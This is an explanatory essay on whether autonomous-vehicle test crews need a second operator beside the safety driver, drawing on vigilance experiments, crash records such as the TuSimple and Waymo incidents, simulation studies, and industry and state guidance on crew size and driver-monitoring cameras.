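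In the control room, *k* was about 1.9. If a safety driver relaxed that much, the second operator would have to catch nearly half of what the driver missed for the crew to do as well as a driver alone. An operator who spends most of the drive looking at a laptop is unlikely to manage that.

### Do these results apply to a test crew?

Most of the experiments gave both people the same task. A safety driver and a second operator have different tasks, which should make loafing less likely, because the driver can't rely on the operator to brake and the operator can't rely on the driver to write the notes. A developer can also see from the log who took over and who tagged what. Two of Cymek's three conditions for loafing, that contributions are interchangeable and that they are anonymous, are therefore largely absent.

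But dividing the work also removes much of the overlap that makes a second person useful as a backup. If the operator only reads the display and the driver only watches the road, nobody checks the driver's work. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, by contrast, argues that a team can attend to a wider range of cues than one person. This helps with errors that appear only on the screen, but not with a pedestrian whom the software has missed.

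The third condition, a partner who is good at the task, is certainly present in a test car, and it applies to the software as well as the colleague. A perception display resembles the visible marks in Cymek's second experiment, because it shows the operator what the usually reliable software has already found. The operator may then check the objects with boxes around them and pay less attention to the rest of the scene, where any pedestrian the software missed would be. Cymek's results give mixed support for this worry. Second inspectors searched faster than first inspectors, but they didn't find significantly fewer unmarked targets than people working alone.

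Cymek's participants also sat behind partitions and couldn't warn each other, and anything either person found automatically counted for the pair. In a vehicle, the operator has to speak and the driver has to react within seconds, so the laboratory results are too favourable to pairs. On the other hand, colleagues who can see and hear each other can notice when one of them is drifting off, which Cymek's participants couldn't do.

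The laboratory events were also far more frequent than dangerous errors in a mature test vehicle. Bergum and Lehr's trainees saw a signal every ten minutes even in the slow condition, and Cymek's inspectors had 36 targets in about an hour. If loafing grows as people learn that nothing goes wrong, as it did over 48 minutes in the control room, we can learn little about a crew's hundredth shift from an hour in a laboratory. Professionals may loaf less than students because a mistake could kill someone, but no one has measured this in a test vehicle.

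Developers could directly estimate how often second operators fail to notice that an object is missing from the display. They could remove a box now and then, without affecting the driving, and record whether the operator noticed. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts fake weapons into X-ray images, partly because screeners find real ones more often when threats seem less rare. Removing boxes might also keep operators alert, but that is less certain. Bergum and Lehr's trainees did no better when shown extra signals that they could easily tell from real ones, although earlier experimenters had seen improvements with fake signals that looked real. The removals would also have to be rare enough, and safe enough, that a call-out about one didn't cause a needless emergency stop.

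No published experiment appears to have compared safety drivers working alone with safety drivers sitting beside an operator who watches the display, using the same hidden failures for both groups. Skitka's flight crews divided the work in the most similar way. The most similar study in a vehicle is the test-track study by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, but a supervisor sat beside every driver, so there were no solo drivers for comparison.

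Such an experiment would have to be large. If lone drivers miss 5% of failures and pairs miss half as many, researchers would need about 900 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With six failures per drive, that means 150 lone drivers and 150 pairs, or more if some drivers are consistently better than others. Fewer would be needed if the failures were harder to catch. Wang's simulator drivers missed about 15%, and detecting a fall from 15% to 7.5% would take about 275 failures in each group. A well-funded simulator laboratory could run that experiment, but the frequent failures would again keep the drivers unusually alert.

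## What do the records of road testing show?

No public dataset appears to separate crashes of test vehicles with one person aboard from crashes of those with two. Such data could partly make up for the missing experiment. The remaining evidence is a few individual crashes, Waymo's simulations of crashes that its drivers prevented, and small studies of people who supervised automated buses.

### What companies have to report

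Companies that test in California must report collisions to the state. After a crash in Mountain View on 19 October 2018, Waymo (2018) filed a form with spaces for the driver's name, licence number and date of birth, but none for the number of crew members. A second operator would appear only if the company chose to mention them in the written description of the crash.

California has published annual reports of disengagements, which are switches out of automated mode. Their usual format gives the date, location and cause of each one, whether a driver was present, and whether the driver, the system, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it, but has no column for crew size. If the second operator shouts and the driver takes the wheel, the disengagement counts as initiated by the driver, and the second operator's part goes unrecorded. A crew that takes over early reports more disengagements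 than one that waits, so a second operator who speaks up could make a company's driving safer but its figures look worse.

The federal records have the same gap. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its reporting instructions included a field for the type of driver or operator, such as a consumer, a person in the vehicle or a remote operator, but not for how many people were supervising. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* lists fields added later, including one for other companies that should have reported the same crash, but apparently none for crew size.

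Even with that field, researchers couldn't calculate crash rates from the federal data, because no national rule requires companies to report how far they drive. NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies can report the same crash. The reporting rules changed when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025, so a change in the number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a change in safety.

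Few of the reported crashes are serious, and many have no crew to study. *Rise of the machines*, a study of crashes involving highly automated vehicles, classified 22% as serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police. Two thirds of those happened in driverless operation, which leaves only about 7% of the total for comparing crews.

### A truck crash with two people aboard

In a slide presentation, TuSimple (2020) described a test driver and a test engineer as "always present on truck". Both were in the cab on 6 April 2022, when one of its trucks veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. No one was injured.

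TuSimple told NHTSA that "the driver and test engineer attempted to engage" the automated driving system before its computer was ready, according to the filing quoted in The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash as “human error”* (2022). According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab hadn't properly rebooted the system, so the truck turned sharply on a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old.

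The engineer's best chance to prevent this crash came before the system was switched on, when they could have checked that the computer was ready and told the driver to wait. There was no hurry, since the driver could have kept steering by hand. In the filing, TuSimple blamed both people for the attempt to switch on the system but didn't say which of them was supposed to make the check, so the engineer may have missed the driver's mistake or made the mistake themselves.

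A call-out would have been too slow once the truck began to turn. According to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*, the driver regained control only after the truck had touched the barrier, even though the driver could already feel and see it turning.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that blaming the crash entirely on human error was misleading. They said a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and a truck shouldn't execute a command even a few hundredths of a second old or turn so sharply at 65 mph. TuSimple later changed its software so that nobody could engage the system unless it was fully functional. For this failure, an automatic check is a better safeguard than a second crew member because nobody has to remember to do it.

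TuSimple said this was the first incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing, the Arizona Daily Star reported. If that is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crash in 285 million miles to one in 1.3 million. The record also provides little evidence about whether a second crew member reduces crashes. If TuSimple always put two people in its supervised trucks, it had no one-person crews to compare them with.

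Most of the public account of what the crew did comes from the company, TuSimple. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal trucking regulator had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one.

### A lone driver who fell asleep

In June 2018 a Waymo minivan with one safety driver hit the median of a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View. Waymo confirmed in a statement that the driver had "disengaged from autonomous mode and let the vehicle drift out of its lane" (Leftlane News, *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car*, 2018).

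The claim that the driver was asleep comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* summarises their account. The driver seemed to doze off after about an hour on the road and touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving system. The driver did not respond to the bell signalling that the car was in manual mode, or to the alert that followed. The crash damaged a tyre and the bumper.

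A second person who was awake could have kept the driver talking, noticed the signs of drowsiness or suggested a break. On hearing the bell, they could also have shouted or shaken the driver awake, although the reports don't give the number of seconds between the bell and the impact. None of this would have required a perception display.

Waymo apparently drew the same conclusion. Quartz reports that it changed its night shifts to two safety drivers, after earlier reducing many crews from two to one. There are no published figures on drowsiness or crashes before and after the change, so it shows only what Waymo thought would help.

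The driver in this crash was there only to supervise the system, but the car was in manual mode when it hit the median, so a count of crashes under automated control would leave the crash out.

The crash that Waymo reported on 19 October 2018 shows that crews need to avoid bad takeovers as well as late ones. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes how the driver took control after a car on the left moved abruptly towards the test vehicle, which then collided with a motorcyclist and injured them. Waymo doesn't say whether anyone else was in the vehicle. A second operator who had already called out the motorcyclist's position might have helped the driver choose a safer response. Shouting "take over" would have made no difference, because the driver did take over.

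### Simulating the crashes that drivers prevented

Crash records leave out collisions that a safety driver prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often this happened by simulating what each vehicle would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. It covers 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

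The simulation begins at the moment of the takeover, with the vehicle's actual position, speed and acceleration. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was running at the time and calculates the path the vehicle would have taken. It then checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.

Two vehicles can overlap in the simulation even if they wouldn't have crashed on the road. Suppose the system starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, so the driver takes over and keeps going. In the simulation, the vehicle slows down and the car behind follows its recorded path through it, though a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with one from a model of how people respond to a likely collision, including their reaction time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the vehicles still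 touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

When takeovers were simulated without the driver's intervention, 27 of them, less than 0.1%, ended in contact. There were also 20 real contacts, 19 with a safety driver at the wheel and one in driverless operation. By this estimate, safety drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%, excluding the driverless one. In two of the 19 real contacts, the driver had already taken over and probably made the impact less severe.

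Some of the prevented contacts would have been serious. In one simulation, the Waymo vehicle braked to a stop at night before a car travelling the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. In another, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo slowed from 44 to 31 mph before the impact.

Waymo estimated these figures for its own system, using its own models. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, because other drivers might have reacted differently, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have prevented a real collision. The model also gives only one response to each situation, whereas real drivers' responses vary a great deal.

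The results don't directly measure the effect of a second operator, since Schwall and colleagues don't give the crew size. But they do suggest how many contacts a second operator could still have prevented. In at least 13 of the 19 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, much as in most of Uber's earlier incidents. At most six were of other kinds, including one with a car that ran a red light at 36 mph, which an extra lookout might have spotted, and one with a vehicle that reversed into the side of the Waymo at less than 3 mph.

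A developer could adapt the method to estimate what the second operator contributes. It would first use cabin audio to find the takeovers in which the operator spoke before the driver reacted. It would then simulate each one again without the call-out, delaying the takeover rather than removing it, because the driver might have noticed the danger a little later. The simulation should use a range of delays based on how lone drivers respond.

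Suppose the chance of contact is *a* without the call-out and *b* with it. The number of contacts that call-outs prevented is then the sum of *a* − *b* over all these events. For example, if the operator had spoken first in six of Waymo's 27 cases, and half of those takeovers would have come too late to avoid contact without the call-out, call-outs would have prevented three contacts, or about one every two million miles. A call-out that led to a dangerous takeover would reduce the total.

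This would still miss much of the second person's possible value. A driver who stays awake because a colleague is there may never need a call-out, so there is no event to simulate. The developer would have to compare how alert drivers are with and without a partner, perhaps using the cameras that monitor them for drowsiness.

### What operators say about the work

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, studied an automated minibus on public routes near Didcot, England. They interviewed all six safety operators during each of two trials in 2023, and also interviewed the trainer. In the first trial, the minibus drove a 12-minute loop of a business park at up to 20 mph. In the second, it made a 40-minute round trip to a railway station at up to 40 mph.

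The operators, all experienced bus drivers, usually worked in pairs and took turns at the wheel every hour or two. The second person helped passengers and the driver but didn't read a perception display. The study is therefore about having a relief driver and company, and doesn't cover crews in which one person watches the road while the other watches the display.

None of the six reported boredom or trouble concentrating, and they felt less tired than after a normal bus shift. They liked having a colleague who could chat with passengers, and one found it useful to watch his partner and the bus from the second seat. By the second trial, most but not all felt confident enough to work alone, and the bus company let them choose whether to.

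These answers don't show that company prevents boredom, because the operators had many other things to keep them alert. Three of them said they took over between two and four times on each 12-minute loop, not counting places where they always had to. They also pressed buttons at crossings and had short breaks between runs. Flower and colleagues note that the system's limitations may have helped the operators stay attentive. The six operators had also volunteered, were proud of the project and wanted it to continue. Nobody measured their attention or reaction times.

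The operators quickly came to trust the bus, which could become a problem. In the second trial, one operator described the bus mounting a kerb at a roundabout. He didn't take control immediately because the bus often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself.

Operators who worked alone on another shuttle had a harder time. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a service between two residential communities and a medical centre, on which four operators took turns over 13 weeks. The operators reported significant stress and a need for constant vigilance, because the shuttle could brake hard without warning when it lost its positioning signal. The screen showing the signal's status was above the operator's head, where it was hard to read while watching the road.

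That made it harder to restart the system safely. If an operator returned the shuttle to automated mode without realising that it had lost track of its position, the shuttle could brake suddenly or turn sharply. The TuSimple crew made a similar mistake at a much higher speed. Someone assigned to the screen could have checked the system's status before each restart, but moving the screen or blocking unsafe restarts might have worked just as well.

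The two studies don't show that working in pairs removes stress, because the shuttle operators also sat on a seat without a backrest and their vehicle had different faults. Zhong and colleagues collected feedback from the operators but didn't compare them with a two-person crew. The closest thing to a comparison from car testing is one anecdote. A safety driver who had worked 10- to 11-hour shifts alone told Quartz that it was hard to stay focused with nobody to talk to.

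### Why a raw comparison would mislead

If California added crew size to its forms and two-person crews turned out to crash more often, the second person wouldn't necessarily be the cause. Waymo's rule, for instance, was to keep two people for new or unfamiliar conditions, where crashes were probably more likely whatever the crew size. Statisticians call this confounding, because the effect of the crew is mixed up with the effect of the conditions.

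The bias can be large enough to reverse the result. In the hypothetical example below, a second person reduces crashes by 20% on both new and mature software. Pairs drive 80% of their miles on new software, while lone drivers drive 10%.

| Crew | Crashes per million miles, new software | Crashes per million miles, mature software | Crashes per million miles, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
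| Two people | 8 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

Overall, the pairs appear to crash about three and a half times as often, even though they are safer on each kind of software.

Comparing a company's crash rates before and after it changes its crew size also fails to isolate the effect of the second person. A developer usually goes from two people to one as its software improves, so crashes may become rarer despite the loss of the second person. If it restores the second person after a crash, it is likely to add other precautions at the same time, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

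Researchers could reduce the bias by comparing crews that used the same software version on the same routes at the same time of day. Better still, a developer could randomly assign each shift a crew of one or two. This would deal with the confounding, but crashes would still be rare.

Suppose, based on Waymo's figures, that test vehicles with lone drivers have six contacts in 6.1 million miles, excluding those where another vehicle hits them from behind. If a second person prevented half of these, a developer would need about 46 million miles with each kind of crew to detect the difference as reliably as in the simulator experiment proposed earlier. Waymo's whole fleet drove just over 20 million miles on public roads between the start of testing in 2009 and late 2020.

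## When do standards, laws and companies call for a second person?

Crash records aren't enough to determine when a test car needs a second person, so the bodies that advise on crew size have had to rely on judgement. American industry guidance recommends two people while a system is at an early stage, and Pennsylvania used to ask for two on roads with a speed limit above 25 mph. Most of this guidance is voluntary, so developers largely decide for themselves. They tend to start with two people, move to one as the software improves, and then to none.

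### What the industry guidance recommends

SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, published the first edition of J3018, its guidance on road testing, in 2015. That edition largely ignored safety drivers, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE revised it in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, and recommended two people per test vehicle so that they could manage the workload better and keep each other attentive. The safety driver could concentrate on the road while the other person entered data.

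Two months later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, made a narrower recommendation. Its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) advises that during early-stage testing "at least two humans are on board vehicles during test and development". The consortium reasons that the driver can then focus on safety while the crew still monitors all the systems and surroundings. It cites no evidence that two people catch more failures than one.

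The consortium takes its definition of "early-stage" from a US defence scale of technical maturity, where it means demonstrating a prototype in its operational environment. The next stage on that scale is a finished system that has passed its tests. Read literally, the recommendation would cover most test cars on public roads until their design is final. But the consortium gives no mileage or failure rate at which the second person can leave, so a developer could decide that its early stage ended after a few months.

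SAE updated J3018 again in December 2020, adding material from the consortium and raising it from an information report to a recommended practice. In its public summary of the changes, SAE doesn't specify a crew size but advises that "Novice testers should be paired with more experienced testers" (SAE International, 2020). BSI, the British standards body, lists this edition as current.

Governments have mostly not regulated crew size. According to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the US Transportation Department's guidance, reconfirmed in 2018, encouraged developers to show the public how they were considering safety and to establish their own industry norms. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who enforce state vehicle laws, offers voluntary guidelines and takes no position on whether states should regulate the technology (*Safe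 Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems Guidelines*, 2022). Britain's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which the consortium consulted, is also guidance rather than law.

### The co-driver's duties

The consortium calls the second person a co-driver and wants a named person responsible for each task, though either person must be free to raise any concern. The two should tell each other about important objects and situations on the road, and about the system's status. This includes a driver naming a pedestrian so that the co-driver can check the display. The consortium doesn't prescribe wording or say how often the crew should speak.

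The consortium's rules on distraction apply to both crew members. The co-driver can't use a personal phone while the system is driving, but can use the equipment needed to monitor it. The crew should also limit conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle. That would rule out much of the chat that Templeton thinks keeps drivers alert, and that one solo safety driver said he missed. The consortium doesn't discuss this trade-off.

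Both people should take a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, with longer or more frequent breaks in difficult conditions. The consortium found no definitive research on how long test drivers' shifts should be and pointed to the limits for other transport workers, such as 10 hours of driving for bus drivers and 11 for lorry drivers.

The second seat is also used for training. A trainee may make their first supervised trips on public roads as a co-driver, watching how an experienced driver works. This is sensible, but it can mean that the least experienced person in the programme is expected to catch what the driver misses.

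The consortium recommends that developers monitor and record the safety driver's attention, but it makes no such recommendation for the co-driver. A company could follow this advice and still not know whether its co-drivers look at the road for half of each trip or hardly at all. In the earlier model of two watchers, how much the co-driver helps depends heavily on how much of the trip they spend watching the road.

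### Nevada and Pennsylvania

State rules have more often covered the driver's qualifications than crew size. In March 2018, a safety driver in Arizona needed only an ordinary driving licence, Claims Journal reported. California required company training, no at-fault injury crashes and no drink-driving citations in the past ten years.

Nevada considered going further in a 2011 draft of its testing regulations, published by the Nevada Legislature, which included the sentence "Two people must be physically present in the autonomous vehicle at all times". One had to sit in the driver's seat and the other in the front passenger seat. Both needed a driving licence and had to actively monitor the technology while it was engaged, so a second operator who spent the trip typing notes would not have met the requirement.

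Nevada's current statute is less strict. A test vehicle needs one human operator, seated where they can take manual control immediately, and a fully autonomous vehicle needs nobody aboard (Nevada Legislature).

Pennsylvania's transportation department (PennDOT) based crew size on the speed limit. Its *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* (2018), issued four months after the Tempe crash, allowed one safety driver on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. On faster roads, "there must be a secondary safety associate present in the vehicle", in the front passenger seat if the vehicle had one. A company could still use a single driver on those roads if it showed the department a plan for enhanced driver training.

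Under that exception, training can take the place of a second person, but it is only a partial substitute. A better-trained driver may react faster and recognise more of the system's weaknesses. Training helps less when the driver has stopped paying attention, as with the Tempe driver, who had completed Uber's training but was watching a show.

PennDOT defined the associate as someone qualified as a safety driver who provides "support, guidance, relief or other support services". The definition doesn't mention a perception display or watching the road. PennDOT left the details to the company's safety plan, but companies could submit a general safety self-assessment instead. A company could therefore meet the requirement for a second person without telling the state what that person did.

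The associate also had to be able to reach a control that switched off the automated driving system. This control helps only if the vehicle then stops safely by itself or the driver is ready to take over. Otherwise, if the associate switches the system off while the driver is looking at a phone, nobody is steering.

These policies were voluntary, according to Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*, though a company that followed them received a letter authorising its tests for a year. They appear to have lapsed. A state law that took effect in July 2023 gave the department formal authority over automated vehicles. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, allows certified companies to operate them "with or without" a driver and doesn't mention a second person. The Bradford Era's *PennDOT seeks public comment on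 proposed automated vehicle guidelines* (2024) reports that the department consulted on new guidelines in August 2024. The version PennDOT adopted allows driverless operation. The department's web page *AV Operations in PA* lists the 2018 application form as archived.

### From two people to none

Claims Journal reported that in March 2018 Zoox, another developer, had two people in each car at all times, one ready to take the wheel and one monitoring code. Waymo's rule was to use single drivers for validated software, but in 2017 it had already become the first company to run cars in Arizona with no safety driver. Some of its cars still had drivers, and a local councilman saw one with a person at the wheel in the week of the Tempe crash.

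Companies also restore supervision they had removed. Waymo returned to two people on night shifts after a driver reportedly fell asleep, and Uber returned to two people for all its tests after the Tempe crash. In spring 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in that seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked for one. Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need an observer to operate safely, so a change in staffing doesn't necessarily mean a developer has changed its mind about the software.

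Developers argue that they should decide crew size themselves because the crew's work shrinks as the software matures, and a fixed rule would make them keep paying for a second person with little to do. A regulator also can't easily tell which software versions are mature, whereas the developer has the logs.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two people only for the early stage, although it acknowledges that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer.

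A developer can be right that testing has become safer and still lose some safety by removing the second person. For example, suppose a pair misses 2% of the errors that need a human to intervene, and a lone driver misses 5%.

| Stage | Crew | Miles per error | Miles per uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Two people | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Mature software | One person | 20,000 | 400,000 |
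| Mature software | Two people | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The developer can truthfully report fewer uncaught errors after moving to one person, but it would have had fewer still with two. Whether the difference is worth the cost depends on how harmful the errors are and whether the pair actually misses fewer of them. If the second operator is absorbed in a laptop and the driver relaxes, the last two rows could be nearly the same.

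### Robotaxis with a monitor in the passenger seat

Some robotaxi services have put their only employee in the front passenger seat. In April 2022 Beijing allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to run robotaxis this way, with nobody at the wheel. Tesla used the same arrangement when it opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It later moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that used highways, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin with no employee aboard.

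This person sits where a second operator would, but has to watch the road and act alone instead of reading a display and warning a safety driver. Even when customers ride in the back, only this person is supervising the car.

The monitor can respond faster than a second operator who has to shout. In the earlier illustrative timings, a person who sees a danger needs 1.5 seconds to act on it, compared with 2.7 seconds if they have to warn the driver instead. However, the monitor can usually tell the car to stop or pull over but can't easily steer around a pedestrian or accelerate out of the way of a lorry. Stopping is a good response to many errors but a bad one in some cases, such as when the car has already halted on a railway crossing.

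SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) covers only vehicles overseen by an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". SAE's 2019 definition, which the consortium reproduces, describes someone who can use the vehicle's brakes, accelerator, steering and gear selector, so a monitor with only a stop button wouldn't qualify. Such a monitor probably couldn't count as the human operator required by Nevada's statute either, and the company would then have to rely on the exception for fully autonomous vehicles.

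Companies often use a monitor as a step between having a safety driver and having no staff in the car. They can test how the system performs when nobody can steer, while someone aboard can still stop the car and help passengers. This arrangement provides no human redundancy, because nobody else in the car has the job of noticing a hazard the monitor misses.

### Cameras that watch the driver

The main substitute for a colleague watching the safety driver is a camera pointed at the driver. It usually sits on the dashboard or steering column and uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the driver's face and eyes in each picture and estimates which area they are looking at, such as the windscreen, the mirrors or the centre console. When the driver looks away from the permitted areas, a timer starts. If the driver hasn't looked back by the time limit, the car sounds a warning,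 and some systems also notify a supervisor or save the video.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends some form of driver monitoring for all road tests. It suggests live warnings based on alertness, gaze, head position and whether the driver's hands are near the wheel, depending on the system under test. If a company doesn't use live warnings, the consortium recommends that it periodically review its monitoring recordings. The consortium also wants the monitoring equipment to be proven, so that a crew isn't testing two unfinished systems at once.

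The Tempe crash illustrates how much the time limit matters. The driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and, by the earlier estimate, could still have stopped if she had begun full braking 1.1 seconds before it. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, it had to sound at least 2.6 seconds before the impact, which means no more than 3.4 seconds after she looked down. With a two-second limit, she would have braked in time. With a four-second limit, she would have braked half a second before the impact, which would have slowed the car but not prevented the collision.

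This optimistically assumes that she would have looked up, understood the scene and braked as quickly as an attentive driver. The camera would probably have been more useful earlier in the trip. Her long looks towards the centre console would have exceeded any sensible limit on looking away from the road and set off repeated warnings, and a supervisor who received them could have ended the drive.

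A live alert doesn't depend on supervisors checking recordings, as Uber's old video system did. But neither the consortium nor the NTSB measured how many missed failures cameras with live alerts prevent, and Uber made too many other changes at the same time for anyone to isolate the cameras' effect.

A camera that tracks only gaze will not warn a safety driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else. Drivers may also learn to glance up just often enough to avoid a warning.

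| Problem | Attention camera | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looks at a phone | Warns after a set time | Can object, if they notice and are willing to |
| Driver falls asleep | May detect closed eyes or a drooping head | Can talk to or wake the driver |
| Driver daydreams while facing the road | Usually misses it | May notice in conversation |
| Attentive driver overlooks a pedestrian | Can't help | Can shout, if looking at the road |
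| System plans an unsafe turn | Can't help | Can warn, if the display shows it early |
| Engineers need a note | Can't help | Can write one |
| Driver needs a rest | Can't help | Can take over, if qualified |

In the model of two watchers, a camera can lower only *k*, the factor by which the driver's own misses change. It can't catch a hazard that the driver has overlooked, but a good camera could still do more than a poor second operator. If a lone driver misses 5% of hazards, a camera that halves the misses brings the rate down to 2.5%, while an operator occupied with the screen who catches one in ten of the driver's misses brings it down only to 4.5%. A second person who watches the road carefully can do much better than either, but the developer has to know whether its second operator does so.

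The consortium expects driver monitoring to become more important as the technology matures and incidents become rarer. Combined with its advice on crew size, this suggests that the camera would later take over part of the second person's role. But the consortium doesn't say that one can replace the other, and it advises using monitoring from the start.

### Koopman's argument for measuring supervision

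Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the usual guidance relies too much on training. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), he recalls that companies used to claim their tests were safe just because they had a safety driver, until the Tempe crash showed that this wasn't enough. He recommends that every company follow J3018, but finds it "a bit light" on whether the driver is actually reducing the risk. To him, SAE seems to assume that a trained driver will be effective. He says companies should also monitor how effective their drivers are, and regulators should ask them about it.

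The scope of J3018 supports his criticism. SAE International states that the guidelines don't address collecting or keeping data on test drivers' performance, so a company can follow them without gathering the figures that would show whether its supervision works.

Koopman also wants the emergency button and all other takeover functions to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics, because even a perfectly attentive driver can't help if the car doesn't respond. The rest of the test vehicle can still be in development.

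Proving that a crew is effective takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that its crews miss no more than one in 100 of the errors that need a human, a developer would have to observe about 300 such errors without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At Templeton's hypothetical rate of one error in 5,000 miles, this would take 1.5 million miles. At one in 80,000 miles, the figure he cites for Google, it would take 24 million. Engineers would also have to search the recordings for unnoticed errors that did no harm, because otherwise the count would leave out most of the misses.

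Deliberately causing errors would be quicker, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises companies never to do this on public roads. They can do it on a closed track, but drivers there expect trouble and are likely to perform better than they would on a routine shift months into the job. Removing a box from the second operator's display, as suggested earlier, wouldn't change how the car drives, though a cautious company might decide that the same advice applies.

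Developers can collect weaker evidence much sooner. They can measure how long drivers look away, how late they take over, how often second operators look at the road, and how many call-outs come before the driver reacts. These figures would also give the case for flexible staffing a firmer basis. A company that wanted to drop the second person could first show that its lone drivers, with a camera, look away no more and take over no later than drivers in its two-person crews on the same routes and software.
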